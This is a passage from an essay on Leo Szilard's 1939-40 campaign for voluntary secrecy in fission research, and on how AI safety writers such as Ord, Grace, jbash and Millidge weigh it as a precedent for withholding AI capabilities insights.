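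Pegram then released the Columbia papers, partly because of another misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the results, and concluded that they had already spread. But Szilard had told that physicist in confidence, and the physicist had kept the secret. Members of the same department did not know who had been told.

On April 22 Nature printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and begin experiments. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote jointly to the War Office. The paper may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic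 Bomb*, Ord (2022) dates a secret German meeting on fission to April 29, a week after the paper came out.

OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, says that self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused. Weart thinks it had come "within an inch of success". That may be too generous, since according to Ord, Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. Silence would probably have caused a delay of uncertain length. It might also have delayed the British, whose later findings, in Wellerstein's view, were the real impetus for the Manhattan Project.

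### The success of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American and Soviet journals hardly changed. Szilard hoped the US government would help. President Roosevelt had set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium that October under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard suggested to Briggs that young physicists who gave up publishing might need extra pay, because they had not yet made their names. The committee did almost nothing, and the government would not impose censorship. Weart and Quist both report that at the committee's meeting on April 27, 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, who was attending as an observer, suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

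Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he had sent the Physical Review a long set of calculations indicating that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. He also used the paper as leverage. Albert Einstein pointed out in a letter, which an intermediary forwarded to Roosevelt, that the paper would appear unless someone held it up. In April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

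Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Carbon was their only practical candidate, and it turned out to absorb very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, the head of Fermi's department, had decided for publication a year earlier, but he now asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi did. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and abandoned it, although it is uncertain whether the American figure would have corrected them. According to *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002), Fermi did not believe until 1941 that anyone could build a bomb, so he agreed to Pegram's request without sharing Szilard's estimate of the danger.

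In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper he had written for the Physical Review and asked whether to withhold it. Turner had worked out that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new element inside a reactor, and predicted that this element, now called plutonium, would undergo fission. He thought the idea was probably too speculative to do any harm. Szilard saw that separating the new element from uranium chemically would be far easier than separating one form of uranium from another. He asked Turner to delay the paper and implied that an official effort to withhold papers was already under way. Turner agreed, although no such effort existed yet.

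Another paper slipped through on June 15, when the Physical Review printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element between uranium and plutonium in Turner's sequence. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped win over those who still had doubts about secrecy.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a better way to organise it. Szilard and Eugene Wigner, Hungarian physicists he had known for years, had convinced him of the problem. Breit had just joined the National Academy of Sciences and a division of its National Research Council, and at a division meeting he proposed a censorship committee. He became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium and, without waiting for further instructions, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on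 fission. Smyth describes the procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945. When editors doubted whether to publish a paper, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the subcommittee and then told the editors its decision. Within a few weeks, by Weart's account, American fission research was under complete censorship.

Breit later gave some less flattering details in a telephone interview, *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975). Some members of the parent committee had been sceptical, and one later admitted being wrong. Breit described his subcommittee as dealing with isotopes, to avoid mentioning uranium. He and his colleagues trusted the physicists they consulted without official clearance. They did not include Szilard, because of prejudice against him, and someone in a high position raised doubts about the reliability of Hans Bethe, who later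 led the theoretical work at Los Alamos.

Weart writes that physicists ran the whole procedure "with no government participation". This is slightly too strong, since Smyth lists Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee, as a member of Breit's subcommittee. But Smyth also calls the arrangement purely voluntary and praises the scientists' complete cooperation. The censors soon had little to do, because most American physicists moved into war work and stopped writing papers that needed censoring. The arrangement was also public. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications, and that the Physical Review had gone from two issues a month to one.

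The authors eventually got credit. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) traces the papers' release through letters from the journal's archive. In March 1946 Tate listed 18 withheld papers for publication, including two by Glenn Seaborg and colleagues on the discovery of plutonium, which the journal had received in January and March 1941. Tate had consulted the authors, who wanted to publish. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, advised him that an author and editor had no legal duty to consult anyone, but that doing so would be prudent because the Espionage Act might apply. Many of the papers appeared that April. Five years later McMillan and Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize for their work.

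### How AI safety researchers have used the episode

MIRI asked Grace to check whether Szilard deserved his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and successfully reducing the risk. MIRI's *New report* summarises the resulting 72-page study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Grace found that Szilard correctly made several important predictions. His patent did not usefully keep the idea secret, and it did not interest the military. His other efforts were more successful, leading physicists to withhold many sensitive results and encouraging further secrecy. Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. But this may not have made much difference, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

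This is qualified support for the precedent. One can say that Szilard made a reasonable bet without claiming that it changed the war. The study came out three years before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, but none of the five reasons MIRI gave for the policy relies on the study.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) uses Grace's research to ask whether people have ever dealt successfully with a risk like the one from AI. The project looked for cases with six features: a novel danger, little concern among respected scientists, a complicated prediction, a response with few other benefits, little feedback along the way, and action at least fifteen years ahead. It judged Szilard's patent to be a reasonably good example, and thought most of the same points applied to his campaign of 1939 and 1940. But the campaign fits the last feature badly, because Szilard expected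 a European war within a year or so and wanted to start keeping the results from Germany before it began. AI safety researchers who withhold basic theory because of its possible effects a decade later are predicting much further ahead.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, posted long extracts from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* as comments on the forum LessWrong. The extracts include Szilard's appeals for secrecy, but also Bohr's conviction that physics depends on openness because scientists who publish everything can correct one another's errors.

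Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the most general treatment, for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He credits Szilard with keeping both the carbon measurement and Turner's paper out of print, and suggests that Turner asked for advice only because Szilard had a reputation for worrying about secrecy. Ord also argues that Fermi and Joliot had a conflict of interest in opposing secrecy, since they wanted to publish their own discoveries, whereas Bohr opposed it on principle. Ord slightly overstates Szilard's success in 1939 when he writes that Szilard stopped Fermi from publishing on the chain reaction, since Szilard only delayed him by a few weeks.

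Ord questions how far the comparison holds. The world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote, AI is not in itself a weapon, and companies and academics may develop it rather than competing national programmes. He recommends treating the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map. He judges that the atomic scientists' efforts to steer events had notable successes but did not obviously do good overall. He draws his main advice about AI from Soviet espionage, not from Szilard. He argues that if even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two months to two years, researchers cannot leave safety until just before someone builds a very powerful system.

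### The argument and its conditions

None of these authors sets out the full argument from precedent, but its premises would run roughly as follows.

1. Researchers sometimes see a dangerous use for a result before any government is willing to restrict it.
2. Until a government acts, only the researchers themselves can keep the result from spreading.
3. Voluntary restraint can delay dangerous work elsewhere, even if it is incomplete.
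4. Researchers can limit the cost to science and to careers by sharing results privately and publishing them later with proper credit.
5. AI researchers who come across capabilities insights are in a similar position.

It follows that they should sometimes withhold those insights, and that the lack of any law requiring it is no objection.

The record of 1940 supports the first two premises well. Bowen told the physicists to censor themselves, and nobody else was going to do it. The papers that appeared in 1946 support the fourth. The third is harder to establish. Ord reports that German physicists worked out plutonium's potential in July 1940, about two months after Turner, but the Soviets learned of it only through spies in 1943. So secrecy can fail against a rival who makes the same discovery independently and still work against another.

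Most of the disagreement concerns the fifth premise. Six conditions helped the physicists, and not all of them were in place in 1939.

| Condition | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Widely expected | Germany was defeating France; the United States was still neutral | No total war |
| Shared enemy | Nazi Germany, though many thought a bomb remote | Nazi Germany | None that the field agrees on |
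| Few laboratories | Few, but in at least four countries | Few, and only American ones still needed persuading | Many companies, universities and independent researchers |
| Few journals | A handful, with editors willing to help | American journals, chiefly the Physical Review | No; researchers can publish online |
| Respected sponsors | Mostly refugees, with late help from Bohr and others | The National Research Council and leading physicists | Some well-known researchers, but no body with authority over the field |
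| Protected priority | Offered | Offered, and largely honoured in 1946 | No common arrangement |

Protected priority does not explain why the second attempt worked, because Weisskopf's cable had offered it to the French and they still refused. The war, the sponsors and the number of countries involved had all changed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". Weart also suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. By the summer of 1940 Breit could write on behalf of a national scientific body, and he did not need the French to agree.

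AI safety has no equivalent of the fall of France. Some researchers fear advanced AI as much as Szilard feared a German bomb, and that fear may motivate them to keep secrets as the war motivated the physicists. Colleagues who think the danger is small or distant lack that motive, and a voluntary norm needs their cooperation too. Fermi and Bohr show that sceptics sometimes cooperate, but they were sceptical only about the bomb, not about whether Hitler was an enemy.

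The shared enemy also mattered because the people whom the physicists feared in 1940 were outside the agreement, so American laboratories could exchange manuscripts among themselves and lose little. A defender of AI secrecy might reply that only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI systems, and that they could reach an agreement much as the laboratories did. But many AI safety researchers see those companies as the ones that might misuse a capabilities insight. A pact would have to include the companies to cover many of the people most likely to make the next discovery, but including them would give them the secret.

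Breit could review sensitive papers before publication because physicists in 1940 had to submit their work to journal editors, who could send it on to him. This applied even to a physicist who had never heard of Szilard, or who had not seen the connection between neptunium and a bomb. No AI safety organisation has an equivalent check, since an author can now post a preprint without asking anyone. An AI safety norm can influence only people who already know and accept it, and McMillan and Abelson were not in the equivalent group when they published the most sensitive American paper of 1940.

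Protected priority would be the easiest condition to copy. A trusted body could record the date of a withheld result and credit its author later, as the Physical Review did. This would help young researchers, the group Szilard worried about. The body would also need a way to decide when to publish. Tate could release the plutonium letters because the government had already described the discovery in Smyth's account, and he judged that they added nothing to it. A capabilities insight might have to stay withheld until another developer had published the same idea or built a system that used it.

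AI safety therefore has respected sponsors to some extent, and could arrange to protect researchers' credit for being first. It lacks the war, the agreed enemy, and the small number of laboratories and journals. These differences weaken the precedent most for a rule meant to cover the whole field, as Breit's did and as Conjecture hoped its own policy might. They matter less when one person or organisation decides to hold something back. Szilard withheld his reactor paper when almost none of his colleagues were doing the same, and Turner withheld his before Breit's committee was running, after writing to one person whose judgement he trusted.

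## The case that the precedents count against secrecy in AI safety

Critics of AI safety's norms use the same history to argue for more openness. Some accept that governments can keep secrets but doubt that a small community without a government's institutions can do it well. Others, following Niels Bohr, think openness serves even a nuclear-armed state better than secrecy. In a 2023 essay that relied less on history, the machine-learning and alignment researcher Beren Millidge argued that secrecy leaves people unable to tell which of their ideas are dangerous.

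### Informal secrecy and the speed of information

In 2019 Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, reviewed an essay on the Chatham House Rule, under which people at a meeting may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Pace thought even this simple rule had proved more demanding than anyone expected, but that some ideas still needed to stay secret. The commenter jbash, who had spent much of a career on things that people try to keep secret, was much more sceptical, and thought AI safety researchers had an unrealistic and sometimes romantic idea of what secrecy could do.

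jbash argued that once more than two or three people know something interesting, it will eventually leak, and secrecy affects only how fast it spreads. The people who hold a secret have some control over that speed within their own group and at its edges, but once the information reaches another group, the speed depends on that group's habits. Information also spreads in jumps. An idea may go unnoticed for a long time, then reach someone who sees an implication that everyone else missed. Something like this happened in 1940, when researchers at Berkeley published a letter on neptunium without connecting their work to fission, and readers in Britain made the connection.

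Independent rediscovery makes the spread of information even harder to control. According to jbash, having a new idea is a sign that conditions have made it easier for the next person to have it too. In computer security, jbash had seen many people find the same bug independently. Sometimes a small group closely guards a secret that a larger group has long treated as common knowledge.

If this is right, a policy like MIRI's slows MIRI's friends more than its rivals. Suppose MIRI keeps an important discovery quiet. Other alignment researchers will hear of it late, through rumour, and each will have to work out what they may repeat and to whom. MIRI can't solve this by telling everyone who needs to know, because it doesn't know who they are, especially if they are secretive too. A large company or government laboratory that obtains the discovery can tell its whole staff at once. It is also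 better at keeping its own secrets, so whatever it builds on the discovery will be slow to reach alignment researchers.

jbash thought the AI safety community's one advantage over such institutions was speed. Its members could understand a new idea, build on it and change course quickly, but they were weak at coordinating large projects with agreed goals. Secrecy would slow them down without improving their coordination. It would also reduce their influence, because they often have to argue against a project that everyone else supports, and few people will abandon a project without a detailed explanation of why they should.

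Pace replied by distinguishing the confidences friends keep, the secrecy of companies such as Apple before a product launch, and attempts by some organisations to keep secrets from foreign governments. Pace largely agreed that a major government could get what it wanted, but thought Apple's level of secrecy was achievable and useful. The commenter answered that Apple is a single organisation with a clear boundary and effective enforcement, and that its secrets need to last only two or three years. A rival's employee who stole one could not safely use it, because the rival might fire them or call the police. A government that obtained an important idea about AI would have no such reason to hold back.

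Pace's more important point was that secrecy can be worthwhile even if governments get through it. Many excellent researchers work outside government and have no spies. If they cannot read an idea, they cannot build on it, and progress on a potentially dangerous technology slows considerably. Pace gave OpenAI's release of GPT-2 as an example of more careful publication. jbash pointed out that this was a poor example, because OpenAI had published its methods and withheld only the trained network, which would do little to slow other researchers. But this doesn't affect Pace's argument, since a company could withhold its methods too.

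Neither of them measured whether informal secrecy slows allies more than rivals, so the physicists' experience is useful evidence. Their 1939 attempt led to misunderstandings over who knew what, much as jbash would have predicted. Breit's committee avoided these in 1940 by working through journal editors. Its secrecy was voluntary but had a formal boundary, whereas jbash objected to withholding things without strict controls or institutional boundaries. Conjecture's access lists come closer to meeting that objection than MIRI's one-sentence rule does, although they cover only one organisation.

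Some veterans of the Manhattan Project went further and doubted that even a state could gain much from secrecy. Swansont's *Is Secrecy Worth It?* reports that the founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists insisted there was "no secret to be kept". Soviet physicists were just as able to discover facts about nature, so controlling scientific information could at best slow them slightly. This claim concerns basic science and leaves open how much a state gains by guarding engineering details.

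The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Some defenders of withholding accept that nothing they know is immediately dangerous, but hope to build a long-term lead for safety-minded projects, which they could not do if they shared everything along the way. One critic replied that a group can hide a small, specific trade secret but not a large body of knowledge it is still developing. *Open source weaponry*, a May 2025 post, estimates that closed development would probably give a single organisation less than five years before others stole or replicated its work. Its author doubts that this is long enough to solve alignment for systems far more capable than people.

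*My Mental Model of Infohazards* goes further than jbash did. It argues that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everybody knows it, and that nothing can be very dangerous once everybody understands how it works. Its author acknowledges that few alignment researchers agree. The plutonium papers are a counterexample to the first claim, since Breit's committee, the journal's editor and several authors kept them out of print for years. The second claim is also doubtful, because people may fully understand a weapon and still have no defence against it.

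### Bohr and Kantrowitz on openness between states

Bohr objected to secrecy on principle before the war. Edward Teller, who took part in a meeting at Princeton where Szilard and others tried to persuade Bohr, remembered him insisting that secrecy must never enter physics. According to Weart, Bohr agreed to cooperate anyway and drafted a letter to his institute in Copenhagen, asking colleagues working on fission to cable him their results and wait for a reply before publishing.

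After Niels Bohr learned in England about the Allied bomb project, he turned to relations between governments. Robert Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that the news came to Bohr as a revelation, much like the discovery of the atomic nucleus. Bohr thought that the Allies should talk to the Soviet Union about the future control of atomic weapons while it was still their ally, but he failed to persuade Roosevelt or Churchill. In June 1950 he argued publicly, in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security". He wrote that any argument for restricting information in the national interest had to be weighed against the shared knowledge and reduced tension that openness would bring.

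Bohr asked states to be open with one another so that they would have less to fear. A state that published everything while its rival published nothing would not get this benefit. The Soviet Union opened up decades later. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), from a conference on Bohr's letter, Frank von Hippel argues that this openness helped to end the nuclear arms race. Between 1986 and 1989 Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's leading technical adviser on nuclear arms control, started several initiatives that exposed Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny. Foreigners could then check what the Soviet Union was doing without needing to learn how to build a bomb.

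The same distinction applies to AI. A company can let outsiders examine how capable its systems are and how it tests them without explaining how to train one. *Open source weaponry* calls for this kind of openness, among others, including information about the values and capabilities of every organisation that develops superhuman AI. A researcher could follow Bohr in demanding such openness and still withhold an insight that would help others build more capable systems.

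Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth physicist who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, thought that openness would benefit a democracy even if the other side did not reciprocate. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) takes its title from Bohr's remark that secrecy is a dictatorship's best weapon and openness should be a democracy's. Kantrowitz conceded that publishing more also strengthens adversaries, but he thought a democracy gains more than they do. He pointed out that technology had developed fastest in the most open societies and took their survival as evidence that openness had been tested in competition. He limited the claim to military technology during a long peacetime rivalry. He considered secrecy and surprise essential in war and did not object to hiding the positions of submarines.

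Kantrowitz's explanation starts with the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. New ideas often come from young outsiders, who usually have to win support outside an organisation before anyone inside it will listen, and this is much harder when the project is secret. Secrecy also protects what Kantrowitz called "cherished errors", mistakes that powerful people have political, financial or personal reasons to defend. In open science, critics attack these mistakes at meetings and in journals, but inside a secret project the dispute tends to become a political fight, even if both sides use scientific language. Kantrowitz thought this mattered most for large advances, which depend on discoveries that nobody could have planned.

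MIRI's failed search for new foundations for AI was an attempt at such a large advance, but nothing MIRI has published shows that anyone involved defended a cherished error.

Kantrowitz's other main charge was that secrecy breeds corruption. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order on classification, like its current successor, forbade officials to use secrecy to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment. Kantrowitz read these prohibitions as a list of the uses of secrecy. He argued that people learn by watching colleagues that such abuses work and are safe, so the abuses spread gradually. That would explain why secrecy could succeed during the Second World War, when the organisations were new and the people who joined them had brought the habits of open science. He was convinced that a long-established secrecy system would have produced very different results.

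Kantrowitz's best evidence came from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open academic research on codes because he feared it would show other countries that their codes were insecure and might lead to codes that even the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz reasoned that if a handful of mathematicians without access to secrets could find techniques that foreign governments' secret programmes would miss, they might also find techniques that the American programme had missed. Open research would then warn the United States about weaknesses in its own codes. Cryptographers already had a related rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

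Kantrowitz wanted the government to pay for similar open research alongside its secret work on missile defence. A defence system would have to distinguish real warheads from decoys, and he agreed that particular decoy designs should stay secret. But he wanted scientists to study the underlying problem in public, so that voters could judge whether the system might work. Many AI safety researchers want a similar division in their own field, with open research on the general problem and secrecy for specific techniques. MIRI had difficulty applying this division because it did not know which category its theories belonged to.

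*Presidential Advisors*, published in The Harvard Crimson in 1972, presents a similar view of secrecy. After thinking about the Pentagon Papers, the leaked government history of the Vietnam War, the speaker concluded that secrecy had harmed the United States far more than complete openness would have. Like Kantrowitz's claim about decay, this is an insider's overall impression, and nobody has worked out the harms on each side.

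### What the debate over Kantrowitz left unsettled

A sympathetic reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum later found the arguments in Kantrowitz's essay plausible but noted that it gave few examples and even fewer sources. Private companies were an obvious problem for his argument, since they routinely develop products in secret and do not seem to fail in the way he would predict.

A participant who worked on biological risks objected that a list of arguments for openness cannot show how much openness to have. Most people value personal freedom and know that psychiatric detention can go terribly wrong, but those beliefs don't settle what the rules on detention should be. The participant also doubted that secrecy makes institutions steadily worse. The National Security Agency, defence contractors and the Pentagon's research agency had done secret work for decades, and their 1980s work did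 not look dramatically worse than their 1950s work. Perhaps bigger budgets had hidden the damage, but the participant thought that people who claimed decay should have to demonstrate it.

The reviewer replied that the Manhattan Project could not settle this, because Kantrowitz had already allowed for short wartime successes. The real test would be a major achievement by an institution that had worked in secret for a long time. The participant had already mentioned a possible example, the National Security Agency, which probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. This one example counts against the idea that long secrecy destroys an organisation's ability to do original work, though it does not show that the agency did better in secret than it would have in the open.

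The disagreement matters for AI safety because the two views lead to different policies. If the harm from secrecy stays constant, an organisation can continue it for as long as the benefits are larger, but if the harm grows over time, even a justified policy should have an end date. MIRI's policy had no end date, and MIRI was prepared to accept very long delays.

The participant proposed choosing the method of disclosure that gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. In many cases this means publishing openly, because there are no bad actors, or they already know the information or could not use it. In others it means telling only selected people. For instance, terrorists may be much worse than the FBI at finding vulnerabilities, so the FBI should not blog about the ones it finds. The participant said that al-Qaeda had begun to explore biological weapons after learning that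 the United States was worried about them. But selective disclosure can backfire, because security researchers who hold back their findings may fall behind criminals who freely trade tips.

Conjecture's "private" level is a form of selective disclosure, since it lets the company share a result with particular alignment organisations. But AI researchers lack the shared enemy that the physicists had in 1940, which makes it harder to identify the good actors. jbash's objection also still applies, because the person who could make the best use of a result may be someone its discoverer has never heard of.

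Another participant argued for extra caution because a researcher can publish a withheld idea later but cannot take back a published one. When many people hold the same idea, whoever is most optimistic about the consequences can release it, even if most of the others think that unwise. This is called the "unilateralist's curse". Szilard faced this problem in 1939, when the French could end the arrangement by themselves.

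Kantrowitz's argument has a further weakness as advice to AI safety researchers. He favoured openness because it sped up research, and he wanted military technology to advance faster. People who fear advanced AI want capabilities research to slow down. If openness speeds up research, they have reason to publish safety work and withhold capabilities work. His warning about corruption avoids this problem because it applies to any organisation that hides its decisions from critics.

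A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* agreed that abstract arguments about secrecy settle little, but thought the empirical evidence so far favoured openness. The commenter warned that this could change quickly, and also expected competition to reduce the value of any one developer's lead, because cheap AI systems can do much of the work of expensive ones.

### Millidge's objections

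Millidge joined the alignment field convinced that researchers should keep dangerous ideas secret, but changed position after seeing the norm in practice. In the essay, Millidge still holds that someone who finds a completely new way to train AI systems 100 times faster should generally keep it quiet. But Millidge argues that people in the field apply the label "infohazard" far too easily, usually in good faith, and that nothing corrects them when they are wrong.

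Secrecy cuts researchers off from other people, their usual source of correction. An outsider may know that someone has already tried an idea, or may see at once why it would fail. In machine learning, however, criticism alone is often not enough. Many clever ideas don't work, or stop working on larger systems, and many successful ones sounded foolish at first, so the only way to find out is to run careful experiments. People who think their idea is dangerous usually go on believing in it without running them, because the experiments are tedious and colleagues may disapprove of capabilities work.

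People who keep an idea secret also tend not to search the literature, since they don't intend to pursue the idea. Millidge often heard people describe a secret idea as extremely dangerous, then found that it had been public for years and had produced mixed results. Even a thorough search can mislead, because academics seldom publish failures. Several doctoral students may have tried an idea and given up without leaving any trace in the literature. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and they share results and test them quickly, so Millidge thought a simple idea that nobody seemed to have tried had most likely failed already.

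Claiming to have a dangerous idea also brings status, because it implies that the person is clever enough to have a powerful insight and responsible enough not to use it. Listeners cannot challenge the claim without hearing the idea, so a person who exaggerates loses nothing. Millidge compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against a stock, so its price rises too high, and, less charitably, to socialist intellectuals who all say they have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to start them.

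Access to secrets can become a mark of rank inside an organisation. Managers decide what counts as dangerous, and people on secret projects appear more trusted than their colleagues. Leaders can defend a decision by saying that the reasons are too hazardous to share, and a cynical leader could use the same excuse to isolate critics or threaten whistleblowers. Quist describes a similar problem in government, where an official claims inside knowledge and citizens or members of Congress have to accept that they would agree if they had it too. Kantrowitz had observed that people who work with secrets gain status from access to deeper ones.

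Millidge also thought that secrecy rests on a mistaken picture of science, in which one genius solves the main problem. Most progress comes from large numbers of people building on one another's work, and alignment will probably need many of them. A small group of trusted insiders could review secret ideas, but requests would soon overwhelm it, and most of the necessary insights would come from people outside it. In 2012, the image-recognition program AlexNet drew many researchers to neural networks. If only the machine-learning experts of that year had been allowed to see later advances, Millidge argued, almost everyone who has since contributed would have stayed out of the field, and progress would have been far slower.

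This example has the same problem as Kantrowitz's argument, because someone who fears advanced AI might wish machine learning had developed more slowly after 2012. Millidge's point is stronger for alignment research, which has to keep pace with a larger field whose members share their work freely.

The essay relies on what Millidge saw and heard, and it doesn't count false alarms. People who shared their secrets with Millidge may also have been less worried about them than people who told nobody, so the ideas that turned out to be old or useless may not be typical of the rest. But secrecy also prevents defenders of the norm from showing that the ideas nobody shared were any better.

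Some replies question how much useful feedback secrecy prevents. One charitable funder had published its reasoning in detail for nearly a decade and could think of very few cases where a comment from an unexpected source had changed its mind. Most useful criticism came from a small number of well-informed people who followed its work closely. If alignment research is similar, a trusted circle could provide most of the feedback that publication would. But the funder was judging arguments about where to give money, and reviewers cannot determine by discussion whether a training technique works.

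A defender of MIRI's policy also argued that many social incentives in machine learning as a whole favour publishing, and that few people seriously consider withholding a result because of its risks. Someone who does withhold one gives up a paper, and with it a chance of a better job. Millidge's claim about status therefore fits researchers who put away finished results much less well than it fits people who would never have written the paper and risk nothing by calling the idea dangerous.

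Others in the community want much more restraint than MIRI asked for. One author on LessWrong urged people not to post any ideas or research about AI, because every small delay in capabilities makes it slightly more likely that alignment will be solved in time. In this author's view, one person's silence helps a little even though others publish dangerous work every day. This reasoning depends on the assumption that a typical post helps capabilities more than alignment, which Millidge thinks people are bad at judging.

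Millidge would accept a claim that an idea is hazardous only if there is strong empirical evidence for it and the idea meets four conditions:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
3. Machine-learning researchers do not already know about it.
4. It has no implications for safety and would help only capabilities.

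Much of what MIRI and Conjecture wanted to protect would not meet these conditions. MIRI's theories had no practical use yet, so they would fail the first two. Conjecture's ban on revealing an interest in published techniques would fail the third. A new method might pass if Conjecture had tested it and found that it trained large networks faster.

Millidge's standard would also have treated the physicists' secrets differently from one another. Fermi and Anderson's carbon figure was a measurement, the kind of evidence Millidge asks for. Turner had only a prediction about plutonium, so by that standard he should have published it. As Weart notes, that line of work led to the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Millidge could answer that physicists had a well-tested theory for judging Turner's prediction, whereas nobody can reliably predict whether a new training method will work. That is a good reason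 to be more sceptical of untested ideas in AI than in nuclear physics, but an untested idea in AI could still be dangerous to publish.

Gathering the evidence is itself risky. To show that an idea works at scale, someone has to develop it and run it on expensive hardware, probably with help from colleagues. By then the organisation has done the capabilities research it was worried about, and more people know the result.

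The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, because many alignment researchers do not believe that safety work can be separated from capabilities work. Better predictions of which plans people will approve of might make a system safer, but general improvements in prediction or in understanding plans also make it more capable. Under Millidge's wording, an idea that helped safety a little and capabilities a great deal would not qualify for secrecy.

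## Whether the danger lies in ideas, materials or code

Millidge wanted evidence that an idea works on real systems before anyone calls it hazardous. Getting the atomic bomb to work took about half a million people and $1.83 billion. That effort needed uranium and factories, which governments could guard, while AI safety researchers have only ideas to guard. One could therefore argue that the nuclear precedent has little to teach them. The argument holds well for the uranium bomb, less well for the plutonium bomb and hardly at all for cryptography.

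### What the money for the bomb bought

Ord gives a breakdown of what the Manhattan Project spent.

| Expense | Share |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee: mainly plants for enriching uranium | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington: plutonium production | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico: bomb design | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Everything else, including special materials, aircraft and overheads | 12% |

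Oak Ridge took so much effort because only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. One plant forced uranium gas through porous barriers, and another used magnets to bend beams of charged uranium. The uranium bomb itself was comparatively easy to design. An explosive charge fired one piece of uranium down a barrel at another. A foreign physicist who had complete drawings of the bomb but no enriched uranium could not have built it.

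The United States and Britain also tried to control the raw material, and by the end of the war they held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. According to the head of the Soviet programme, uranium that Soviet forces found in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. But controlling the ore helped only for a while, because low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control permanently.

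Spending, however, is an imperfect guide to what was difficult. Ord divides the work into "insight", the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make, and "grind", the steady progress that comes from money and labour. The scientific work cost only 8 per cent of the total, because physicists' salaries were small. But no country could have found many more first-rate physicists during the war, whatever it paid.

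The plutonium bomb shows how much an insight could save. Szilard had been right that chemists could extract plutonium fairly easily. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. But the plutonium bomb was much harder to design. Reactor plutonium contains an impurity that starts the chain reaction too early, so firing the pieces together with a gun would be too slow. The designers at Los Alamos had to use precisely shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, a method called implosion. Ord doubts that they would have finished in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

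The results that Szilard's campaign kept out of print in 1940 were therefore worth hiding, because both the carbon measurement and Turner's prediction concerned the cheaper route. Other ideas saved material too. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with uranium and moderator uniformly mixed, and in 1940 they calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. After spies reported in 1943 that the Allies were using natural uranium, the physicists almost immediately thought of arranging the uranium in separate lumps, which works. During the war, American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on enriching uranium in centrifuges. Small teams later made centrifuges about 50 times as efficient as the other methods by making fairly minor changes with existing engineering techniques.

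Even so, an idea was useful only to people who were ready for it. Soviet physicists published the properties of graphite and heavy water as moderators, and American physicists published the discovery of neptunium. Ord found that the countries with the most to gain from these papers seem not to have noticed them at the time.

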